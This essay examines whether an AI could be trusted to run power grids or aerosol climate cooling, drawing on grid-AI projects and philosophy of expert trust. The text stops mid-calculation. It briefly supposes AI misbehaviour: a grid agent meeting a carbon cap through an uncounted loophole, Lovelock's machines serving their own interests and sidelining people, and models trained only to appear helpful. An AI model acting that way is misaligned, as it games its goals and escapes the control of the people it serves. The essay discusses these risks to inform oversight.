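# Trusting an AI with control of power grids and the climate, and how its judgement could be verified

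## What handing climate control to an AI would involve

Climate control by artificial intelligence (AI) could mean several different jobs. An AI could decide which power stations run and how much power they produce. It could set the temperatures and flows inside a cement works, or run the cooling of an office block or data centre. The most far-reaching job would be choosing how much reflective material aircraft release into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, which is called stratospheric aerosol injection and which nobody has carried out at scale. In each case, the AI's output would change what a physical machine does, either directly or through a human operator.

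Machines have done some of this work for a long time. Engineers call anything that reads a system's state and sets its inputs a controller, whether it is a thermostat or a trained neural network. Most controllers use feedback, which means they measure the gap between the actual and the desired state, correct the input, and measure again. Anyone can read the rule a thermostat follows, but a large trained model follows a rule that nobody wrote and that its makers can only partly work out.

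The main reason for wanting such a model is the grid's complexity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, handles roughly 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Wind and solar power make its supply harder to predict each year. Small devices also add to operators' work. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes "virtual power plants" that pool rooftop panels, car batteries and thermostats. A room of people can't coordinate thousands or millions of these devices by hand in real time.

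### Speed, spread and reversal

The candidate systems differ considerably in how much harm a bad decision could do and how much time people would have to notice it.

| System | How fast it responds | How far a mistake spreads | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or data-centre cooling | Minutes to hours | One site | Usually, by going back to the ordinary controls |
| Industrial plant | Seconds to hours | The plant, sometimes its neighbours | Spoiled product, yes; an explosion or toxic release, no |
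| Grid dispatch | Seconds for frequency, minutes for schedules | A whole interconnected grid | Power returns in hours or days; some of the harm is permanent |
| Stratospheric aerosol injection | Months to years | The whole planet, unevenly | Partly: the particles settle in a year or two, but the damage of a bad season stays |

Power grids need fast control because generators have to supply electricity at almost the moment customers use it. Frequency shows whether supply matches demand, and Britain's control room holds it at 50 hertz, as Ahmadi explains in *Volta programme*. If demand outruns supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Protective devices then disconnect equipment to prevent damage, but each disconnection can put more strain on what is left. CSIS warns that this instability can grow into cascading failures and widespread blackouts. No person can step in within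 the first second or two, so people handed part of this job to machines long ago.

On a power grid, the pressure to delegate comes from the need to act quickly. People using aerosols to cool the climate would have plenty of time to deliberate but very little feedback to guide them. A change in the amount released would alter temperatures over months, and ordinary variation in the weather would hide much of the effect, so whoever chose the dose might wait years to learn whether it was right. Stopping would also be dangerous if greenhouse gases had kept building up, because the warming that the particles had masked would come back quickly.

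### Delegation, reliance and trust

Delegation means giving a system authority to act, and it has several levels. At the lowest level, an AI gives advice and a person decides whether to act on it. At the next, the AI prepares an action and a person approves it before it is carried out. Above that, the AI acts by itself within limits it cannot change, for instance by raising or lowering a plant's output by at most 5%. At the highest level, it acts without approval across the whole task.

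These steps measure how much authority a system has, not how capable it is. A highly capable model may only give advice, while a simple thermostat acts without approval. The steps also become hard to tell apart in practice. A dispatcher who had to approve a new schedule every five minutes would see 288 a day. If the dispatcher had not rejected any for a month, it would be hard to say what the approval added.

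Reliance differs from trust, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, as drivers do when they cross a bridge. Trust adds the expectation that the other party cares about the task, or will at least answer for the result, as a patient expects of a surgeon. People disagree about whether an AI can be trusted in this sense. Engineers often say "trust" when they mean well-founded reliance. ERCOT, for example, lists "trust and accountability" among the aims of explainable AI, and explains the phrase as letting people verify and validate what the software produces.

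Verification means gathering evidence, by test, proof or inspection, that a system will do what its users require. The users must first write a specification, which states exactly what the system must achieve and what it must never do. A specification is hard to write for a system that controls the climate.

An "alien" intelligence is one formed by training on data rather than by a human upbringing, so its strengths and failures do not group together as a person's do. An employer who has seen an engineer design an electrical transformer can assume that the engineer can also read the plate on its side. That kind of assumption is unsafe with a trained model. ERCOT's list of the weaknesses of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, includes a lack of adaptation to physical principles, which few people would expect in a person who could discuss power engineering fluently.

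### AI in power grids in late 2026

Grid companies use AI widely for planning but much less for running the grid. In International Energy Agency surveys cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 54% for grid development. Only 23% used it in daily operations, such as forecasting demand, which is still some way from controlling the grid. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them.

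ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses learned models to forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly for the next day and week. Its 2025 review lists real-time optimisation only as a potential use, in which machine learning might speed up a slow calculation and let staff study more cases. ERCOT has moved faster on planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the operator is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection, the process of connecting new plants and large consumers to the grid.

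Britain is exploring how AI could help run its power grid. Staff at the National Energy System Operator (NESO) schedule generators between a day and four hours ahead, using what NESO's *Volta* describes as a heavily manual process of 47 steps. A £1 million project, planned to run from May 2025 to February 2026, set out to learn whether an AI could recommend those schedules and test alternatives. A larger project, the Grand Optimiser, concerns the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO's *Volta programme* names the partner as Tapestry, a venture within Alphabet, Google's parent company. Woodhouse (2026) describes the planned design as a series of optimisers that look ahead and link each period's schedule to the next. The optimisers would feed decision-support tools, so control room staff would keep their role.

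American national laboratories have built the nearest thing to a grid agent. In GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, language models coordinate specialised agents, including one that schedules generation and another that uses a hurricane forecast to simulate which equipment would fail and how the outages would spread. Language models sometimes produce plausible but wrong figures, so GridMind takes its numbers from conventional, tested software. The paper *GridMind* reports that the system gave consistently correct results with several different language models. The tests used standard grid models, though, and correct results would be harder to get on a live grid with faulty sensors and bad data. The developers call the system a co-pilot that does not replace operators.

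The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) uses a bolder term. Its *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, updated in October 2026, applies the phrase "super intelligence" to image recognition from drones, fast approximations of grid simulations, and agents that set up and run planning studies. Human experts still review the assumptions, validate the outputs and approve the decisions, though NLR says generative models could one day provide "predictive online control". More money is coming through the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to research. Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million project under the programme with several utilities and New York's grid operator. KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026) describes another of its projects, a planned system that would assess stresses on the grid and offer operators solutions.

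None of these projects gives a model authority to control a generator on a live grid, partly because of record-keeping. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who doubted that the typical utility could work out afterwards what data an AI system had used, what it did and why. Formal rules seem to matter less so far. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that ERCOT and its counterparts must meet. Its security standards mostly predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it, according to a post on Energy Central. They are still an indirect obstacle, since ERCOT finds that they limit its use of cloud computing, where other industries do much of their machine learning.

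Plenty of simpler software already acts without approval. NLR points out that many parts of the grid respond to a disturbance without immediate human intervention, such as by diverting power around a fault or tripping a protective device when current surges. These devices follow narrow rules that engineers chose in advance. Dispatch is also largely automatic in Texas, where a conventional optimisation program calculates every few minutes what each unit should produce. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong data going into that program, and some could stay undetected for more than six months, even though people could inspect every line of the program.

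The clearest case of a learned controller acting on its own authority comes from outside the power grid. In 2018 Google announced that an AI system built with its subsidiary DeepMind was directly running the cooling in several of its data centres. The system worked within limits that engineers had set, and staff could take back control at any time. This is the third step of delegation, applied at single sites with ordinary controls available as a backup.

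### A grid under a carbon cap

Suppose a country gives an AI agent the job of dispatching its national grid, which is about the size of Texas's. Every five minutes, the agent sets the output of each generating unit. Total output must match demand plus losses, and no line may carry more than its rating. The agent must also avoid blackouts and keep the grid's carbon dioxide emissions for the calendar year within a fixed limit.

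If p(i,t) is the output of unit i in megawatts during interval t, and e(i) is the carbon dioxide it emits in tonnes per megawatt-hour, the cap C requires that

Σₜ Σᵢ e(i) × p(i,t) × (1/12) ≤ C,

where 1/12 is the length of an interval in hours. The other constraints apply afresh in each interval. The cap ties all 105,120 intervals of the year together, so a choice in April can cause trouble in December.

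Say the cap is 100 million tonnes, and by the end of 20 December the agent has used 97 million. The remaining 3 million would cover eleven average days. Then a cold, windless spell arrives, and meeting demand would take 5 million. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so avoiding the extra 2 million tonnes means doing without 5 million megawatt-hours, or about 19 gigawatts around the clock until New Year. The agent can break the cap or cut off power to a large share of the country in freezing weather. It might also find an option its designers did not think of, such as importing coal power from a neighbour whose emissions the cap does not count. A human dispatcher would telephone a minister. Verification would have to settle questions such as whether the agent would do the equivalent, and how anyone could know beforehand.

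### Lovelock's hope

James Lovelock (1919–2022), the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, argued in his book *Novacene* (2019) that machines would have good reason to look after the climate whether or not anyone checked them. Gaia is his name for the Earth as a single system in which living things and their surroundings together keep conditions fit for life. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020) gives a shortened version of the argument about machines.

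James Lovelock's argument starts from the Sun, which is slowly getting hotter. The Earth has stayed cool enough for life largely because plants on land and in the sea remove carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock expected today's AI to give rise to electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, that would think about 10,000 times faster than people. Because they would live on the same planet, overheating would threaten them too. They would therefore need the organic world to keep regulating the temperature, and he told Science Focus (*James Lovelock*) that they would have to help keep the planet cool "in their own interests". He thought they could easily manage large projects such as building mirrors to reflect sunlight.

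An early reply to Lovelock came from Mind Matters, a site devoted to human exceptionalism. *Our AI Overlords Will Save Earth, Says Prominent Scientist* (2019) objected that he had taken his cue from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and that nature, unlike a game, has no precise list of rules for success. The objection has aged badly as a limit on what AI can do, because learned models now forecast weather, which has no such list either. It keeps some force as a point about goals, because there is no agreed definition of success for a climate as there is for Go.

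A bigger weakness in Lovelock's argument is that the machines' common interest with people might not last. Lovelock himself said they would need organic life "initially at least". Springer Nature Communities' *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* identifies two exceptions in the book. The machines might see no reason to stay on Earth, or they might replace plants with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air. Even if the common interest lasted, it might not protect everything people need. Lovelock put the point of no return at a temperature of about 47°C, but a planet far cooler than that could still be ruinous for farming. He also did not expect people to have much say, and compared their future position to that of a well-loved pet.

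The argument fits the grid agent poorly in any case, because a company trains, runs and replaces the agent, and nothing in its job gives it a stake in the planet's temperature. People who would consider giving it control therefore look for other reasons to trust it, and they disagree about which would be enough. Some would accept a long record of good results, like the one that simple feedback rules have begun to build by controlling aerosol cooling in climate simulations. Others want a mathematical guarantee. A third group, which includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, would settle the goal first. Russell gives the example of a machine that repairs the climate in a way that harms people. A fourth group would leave the decision with people however good the evidence became, and official guidance on AI in infrastructure is closer to this view.

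## How trust in human experts works and how much of it carries over to an AI

People often trust experts to make decisions they cannot check themselves. A patient takes a drug whose chemistry she has never studied, and a minister accepts an engineer's word that the grid will hold up through the winter. Philosophers and psychologists have worked out in some detail when such trust is reasonable. Much of their account depends on facts about people, some of which may not be true of an AI trained on data.

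### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson can rationally believe an expert without holding any of the expert's evidence. The layperson only needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, and may be unable to do the research or even follow the expert's reasoning. Hardwig himself believed that relativity physics was correct, but after a losing struggle with freshman calculus he doubted that he could ever grasp the evidence for it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he thought paradoxical.

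Laypeople can check an expert mostly by asking other experts. Someone who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors about her. Hardwig pointed out that this lengthens the chain of dependence without removing it, and that the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

With an AI, it is less clear what lies at the end of the chain of trust. Suppose a minister relies on a grid company, the company relies on the firm that sells the dispatch agent, and the firm relies on its test engineers. The engineers have evidence about the agent, such as its scores and its behaviour in simulated winters, but they don't have the reasons behind a particular schedule, such as why the agent held back a gas plant on Tuesday afternoon. A human dispatcher would have those reasons. The agent can produce an explanation, but somebody would have to check whether it matches the calculation that produced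 the schedule. The engineers can vouch that the agent's schedules have usually been good, and some philosophers think a belief needs only this kind of reliability to be justified.

This basis differs from the one Hardwig had in mind. He defined an expert as someone who has carried out long and systematic inquiry, and he deliberately left truth out of the definition. Outsiders often can't tell whether an expert is right, but they can usually find out whether she has done the work. A model's training is also long and systematic, but knowing how much training it has had doesn't help much in predicting which questions it will get wrong. Hardwig was also writing only about belief. A minister who believes a forecast still decides what to do about it, but a minister who delegates control to an AI gives up that decision.

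### Arguments and fluency

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made this dependence sound too blind. He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past track record.

Novices find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly, because only a specialist can check most of the premises. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. He was much more cautious about quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. He also cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour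 is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do in adversarial courts.

Language models produce quick, polished answers on nearly every subject, including those they get wrong, so polish is almost no evidence that an answer is true. Developers also tune chat models using people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever the raters find convincing, something like Brewer's market for demeanour. An assured tone is weak evidence too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models questions that most people find easy. An AI judge found signs of doubt in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's, so most of the errors came with no warning. The researchers did not label the correct answers in the same way, so this test can't show whether an answer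 that sounds doubtful is more likely to be wrong.

People also form views of an AI from very little information. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, asked more than 450 people to choose between pairs of imaginary AI products, including a driverless bus and a system for helping jurors. Each person saw one of several descriptions, some fairly technical and others closer to excited news coverage. Participants had no performance to go on, but the wording affected some people's judgements. This is modest evidence about short sales pitches, and it doesn't measure how easily a model could persuade a control-room engineer to make a bad decision.

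An argument deserves more trust if someone can check it, whether it came from a person or an AI. If a proposed schedule comes with the full calculation of flows on every line, an engineer can rerun the calculation in separate software. GridMind, the Argonne system, uses conventional software for its numbers for much the same reason. This kind of checking works well for finding out whether a schedule overloads a line, but poorly for judging whether it takes a sensible risk with December's carbon budget.

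### Agreement between models

An obvious precaution is to ask a second AI. Goldman showed with some simple probability when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim that a schedule is safe, and let X and Y be two advisers who both accept it. The weight of X's opinion is the ratio

P(X accepts H | H is true) / P(X accepts H | H is false).

Adding Y's opinion multiplies this by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

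If Y copies everything X believes, both of these last probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. A guru and a thousand obedient followers therefore count as one adviser. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong, because the ratio is still 1.

Suppose a schedule is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a model approves 90% of safe schedules and 10% of unsafe ones. Its approval raises the probability of safety to 90%. Approval from a second, equally good model with independent errors would raise it to almost 99%. But if the second model also approves 60% of the unsafe schedules that the first one approved, its approval multiplies the odds of safety by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises only to 93%.

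Real models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same one more often than chance. But the link with accuracy is worrying for anyone who plans to use the best available model to check the next best.

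*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Still, the paper plausibly attributes the correlations to companies training on much of the same internet text, tuning their models in similar ways and using similar architectures. In the newer test by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same version of one spatial question.

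Human experts aren't independent either. Goldman noted that people in one field commonly take their views from the same few authorities. Copies of a shared model could be much less independent than that, because they all have the same weaknesses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because they all fail together. Grids are exposed to this risk because an operator that runs short in a cold spell hopes to import power from its neighbours, and they could be short too if their agents made the same mistake.

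### Credentials, interests and track record

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement. A professional body certifies an engineer when its members are satisfied that she has mastered what they consider the basics. The exam covers only a sample of the job, and the examiners assume that someone who passes can do the rest. For an AI, the nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and approval by a testing organisation. Their value as evidence depends on how well success on the sample predicts success on the rest of the job.

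Other AI models also do some of the examining. Kelly and colleagues used a Google model to mark the answers and an Anthropic model to classify the errors. A second model repeated the classification and agreed in 84% of cases. They acknowledged that relying on one company's models for marking could introduce a subtle bias towards that company's models. The risk is small when the right answer is as simple as "four mugs", but it would be larger if models were certifying one another on judgement calls in a control room, where the candidate and the examiner could share blind spots.

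On experts' interests, Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Unlike a paid consultant, an AI earns no fee, but the company that sells it makes money from it and may also supply much of the evidence about how well it works. Researchers test and inspect models to investigate whether they have picked up aims of their own in training, which can't be settled by asking who pays.

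Goldman thought that track record might be the best evidence of all. He argued that novices can check some of an expert's answers because anybody can later answer some questions that only experts can answer now. Ordinary people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Anyone can also judge a repair by whether the air conditioning works again. Many of these problems have countless possible answers, so repeated success is hard to explain by luck.

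A track record carries over to an AI better than the other four kinds of evidence. A dispatch agent would leave a complete log, and customers would notice any outages. But it is hard to tell which system the record describes, because companies replace their models every few months, while a dispatcher with twenty years' experience is much the same person next week. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were still preparing their test, and redirected requests for it to a newer version.

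Goldman also thought that a proven expert's trainees would probably share the expert's skill. The equivalent inference for AI, from a proven model to its successors or the same company's larger models, is shaky. On the strictest measure used by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored lower than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon. An upgraded model may well be better, but the old model's log doesn't establish that, and there is no log at all for stratospheric aerosols.

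### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Even an expert who is nearly always right might not be dependable. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something important to you, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. They concluded that three qualities explain most of a person's trustworthiness. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable.

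A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A capable and honest manager who has no attachment to an employee may use what the employee confides in a way that suits the company. A kind but incompetent one may pass it to the wrong people. Being predictable isn't enough either. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news, so nobody trusts the boss with it.

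Testers can measure an AI's ability, at least in part. Integrity is harder to measure, but some of the usual evidence is available. People judge integrity largely by whether someone's actions match their words, and an auditor could compare the rules a developer has published for a model with logs of what the model did. Benevolence is the hardest to assess, because its definition requires the trusted party to want something, and people disagree about whether a model wants anything. Mayer and colleagues expected evidence of benevolence between people to build up as their relationship developed. Years of dealing with a helpful model would produce more evidence of helpful behaviour, but a model trained only to behave helpfully would produce the same evidence.

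Trust matters less when strong controls are in place. Mayer and colleagues noted that people can cooperate without trust if something outside the relationship removes the risk. Google's data-centre cooling system had fixed limits and a manual override, so Google didn't need to settle whether the AI meant well. As people delegate more to an AI, such controls remove less of the risk, and more depends on qualities that are hard to verify in a model. Some people think an AI can never be trusted the way a human expert is, because it can't answer for what it does.

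### Regular conditions and prompt feedback

Another way to judge expertise is to look at the conditions in which the expert learned. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying the skill of people such as fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

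Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care met both conditions, and could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who make long-range political forecasts meet neither, and in Philip Tetlock's study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In both cases, the experts' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

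Running a grid and cooling the planet both involve several jobs, and the conditions hold for some of them.

| Job | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching supply to demand on an ordinary day | Yes, demand follows the clock and the weather | Yes, within seconds or minutes |
| Staying under a yearly carbon cap | Partly, since it depends on weather months ahead | Running totals are quick, but the final result comes once a year |
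| Preventing a cascading blackout | The physics is regular, but combinations of faults seldom repeat | Rarely, and a quiet year proves little |
| Choosing an aerosol dose | Partly, while greenhouse gas levels keep changing | No, it takes months or years and the weather obscures it |

A dispatcher, human or artificial, could be excellent on ordinary days and unproven in a crisis. Kahneman and Klein called this pattern "fractionated expertise" and thought it was typical of professionals. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting temperature than hail.

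Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a feeling for which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he passed on the disease he had predicted. A grid agent could make a milder version of this mistake. If it always kept far more reserve power running than it needed, the absence of blackouts would seem to confirm that the reserve was necessary.

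An AI can get around one of these limits by practising in simulation, where it can go through thousands of Decembers in the time a person takes to live through one. But it would then be learning how the simulator behaves, and it would do well on the real system only as far as the simulator matches it. Engineers can check that match constantly for a grid on an ordinary day, but for aerosols they would have to wait years for each comparison.

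Kahneman and Klein also described two settings in which a formula does better than a person. Some are highly predictable, so people lose concentration, and others have weak, noisy cues, which a formula applies more consistently. A formula also needs a reliable measure of success, a large body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Loan approval, one of their examples, offers thousands of borrowers. Aerosol control may also have weak, noisy cues, but there is only one planet to learn from, and its greenhouse gas levels keep changing. Even where a formula was clearly better, they wanted people to keep supervising it, though they warned that supervisors tend to become passive once a machine is in charge.

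### From one success to the next task

People usually trust experts with more than they have seen them do. Nobody tests whether an engineer who designs electrical transformers can read, for example. This trust is sound because she had to learn to read, count and recognise objects long before she could study engineering, and anyone judging her has spent a lifetime around people who learned in the same order. Her success at a hard task is therefore good evidence that she can do many easier ones. Fractionated expertise, where someone is skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, limits this inference. But the weak spots tend to be where someone has had little practice or poor feedback, and an outsider can often guess where that is.

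A model doesn't have to learn in that order. To measure the consequences, Kelly and colleagues gave models 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that had different names or a different layout but the same underlying task. The models answered every question six times, without tools.

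The researchers compared two scores. Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets an entire family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model was right c times out of six on a question, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct is

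C(c,4) / C(6,4),

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one in three. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

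Some of that drop is arithmetic, since requiring 16 correct answers in a row will lower a score. The more important result is that failing one question did little to predict failing the others. If a model failed a question because it lacked some skill, it should tend to fail the variants too, but Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind. Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of families right, only slightly above the 77.4% it would have scored if its failures on the four questions had been unrelated. Among the top 12 models, most of the families with any failure had it on exactly one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who had tested the model on only those three would have felt justified in assuming it could answer the fourth.

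Models also tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. An operator who watched an AI most closely on the tasks people find hard would therefore often be watching the wrong tasks.

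There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a power grid. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be for everyday questions. However, most of the models they tested came out after they had finished writing the questions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and a dispatch agent works mainly with numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following families, even on the strict measure. A grid agent would also have tools to check its work.

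One of the less common errors seems more relevant. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. An agent making the same kind of error on a grid would treat an unusual fault as the common one it resembles. Small error rates also add up on a grid, since an agent that made the right choice 99.9% of the time would still get about 105 of the year's 105,120 five-minute intervals wrong.

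### Human experts are opaque and fallible too

Defenders of AI control can reply that people don't meet these standards either. The nurses who recognised infections couldn't at first explain how they did it. Researchers identified the cues they used by going through past cases with them in detail, and some of those cues had never appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled judges are often unaware of what guides them. Grid companies also employ dispatchers without being able to inspect their reasoning.

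Human experts are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests. He then built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. On new patients, the formula almost always did better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied that clinician's own rules the same way every time. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, mechanical methods were more accurate than human judgement in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight.

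*Humanity's First Exam* supports the same reply. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, below the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed the questions people found hardest. They never asked anyone to answer the same question repeatedly or try the variants. People might well have done worse than the models on the strict measure.

The reply answers anyone who objects to AI only because it is opaque or makes mistakes, but an AI's mistakes still differ from a person's. Institutions have had centuries to learn how people go wrong. They limit the length of shifts because people tire, and they ask for second signatures because people overlook things. An AI that never tires but occasionally mistakes one fault for another could get past all of these safeguards. Its mistakes would also be harder to contain, because copies of one model don't differ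 from one another as a country's dispatchers do.

Testing could reduce much of this ignorance, and an AI can be tested more thoroughly than any human expert. Testers can run the same model through the same simulated cold spell ten thousand times, changing the output of one power station at a time, without the model remembering earlier runs as a human dispatcher would.

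## The view that a good record is enough

One answer to these doubts is that people should judge an AI by the results of its decisions, not by how it reaches them. Supporters of this view point out that society already relies on many things nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works, in 1971. Anaesthetists still can't fully explain why their drugs make patients unconscious. These drugs became accepted because they worked on a great many patients and because doctors kept track of the harm they did.

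The view is strongest when we compare the AI with the alternatives, since somebody or something has to dispatch the grid. If an AI has kept the power on through more hard winters than its human predecessors, and burned less gas doing it, a minister who rejects it because nobody can explain its schedules is choosing more blackouts. Explanations don't guarantee success either. Physicians once had a detailed theory of why bleeding cured fevers, even though the treatment didn't work.

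### Reliability without insight

Durán and Formanek (2018) gave the view a philosophical form in *Grounds for trust*. They started from computer simulations, which go through too many steps for any person to check them all. If a justified belief required checking every step, scientists would be justified in believing hardly any simulation. Durán and Formanek instead proposed computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to give true results.

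The idea comes from Alvin Goldman, who also listed the evidence a novice can use to choose between experts. He used the example of an espresso machine, which a drinker can rely on without knowing how it works. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, a good cup tomorrow is more likely, which isn't true of a lucky cup from a bad machine.

The drinker does need some way to tell a reliable machine from a lucky one, and Durán and Formanek named four sources of evidence:

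- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that keep appearing in models built in different ways;
- the history of successes and failures with the techniques involved;
- expert knowledge.

A track record is therefore only part of the case. They also wanted reasons to trust each check, which leads to checks on the checks, and they admitted that they couldn't say where the checking ends.

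A high score can be worthless by itself. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. It was about 95% accurate. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had learned a real pattern in the original photos. Durán argues that its output still doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because facial features alone can't support that conclusion. Developers can also produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. Durán wants a system to tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet.

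Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the reliability required of a system should rise with the stakes. They use a well-known example about a driver who wants to make a deposit on Friday, sees that the bank is crowded, and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, the driver can reasonably go home, but if it would mean disaster, the driver ought to check the opening hours first. By the same reasoning, a record that justifies letting an AI cool an office block might be far from enough to justify letting it run a national grid.

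Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on the people using a computer as well as on the computer itself. A police officer who reads a robot's radiation map will form false beliefs if nobody has explained that the map is designed for radiation from solid objects. An AI that advises dispatchers could likewise be safe with experienced staff and dangerous with new ones. Most people can't assess this kind of reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would have independent certifiers do it. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, design choices and expected problems, so even on this account developers would have to disclose some of how the system works.

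### Feedback control

Engineers make a version of this argument. The climate scientist Ron Prinn asked of geoengineering, "How can you engineer a system whose behaviour you don't understand?" In *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control*, MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues replied that engineers do so routinely, using feedback in heart pacemakers and aircraft to make up for imperfect models. They agreed that ignorance about the climate is a good reason for caution, but said it is an equally good reason for caution about emitting carbon dioxide.

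A simple calculation shows why feedback works. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts of extra heat per square metre (W/m²), which climate scientists call a forcing. A warmer Earth sends more heat back to space. In the climate model that MacMartin and colleagues used, each kelvin of warming, the same as one degree Celsius, sends out another 1.2 W/m². Warming stops when the two balance:

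3.7 / 1.2 ≈ 3.1 K.

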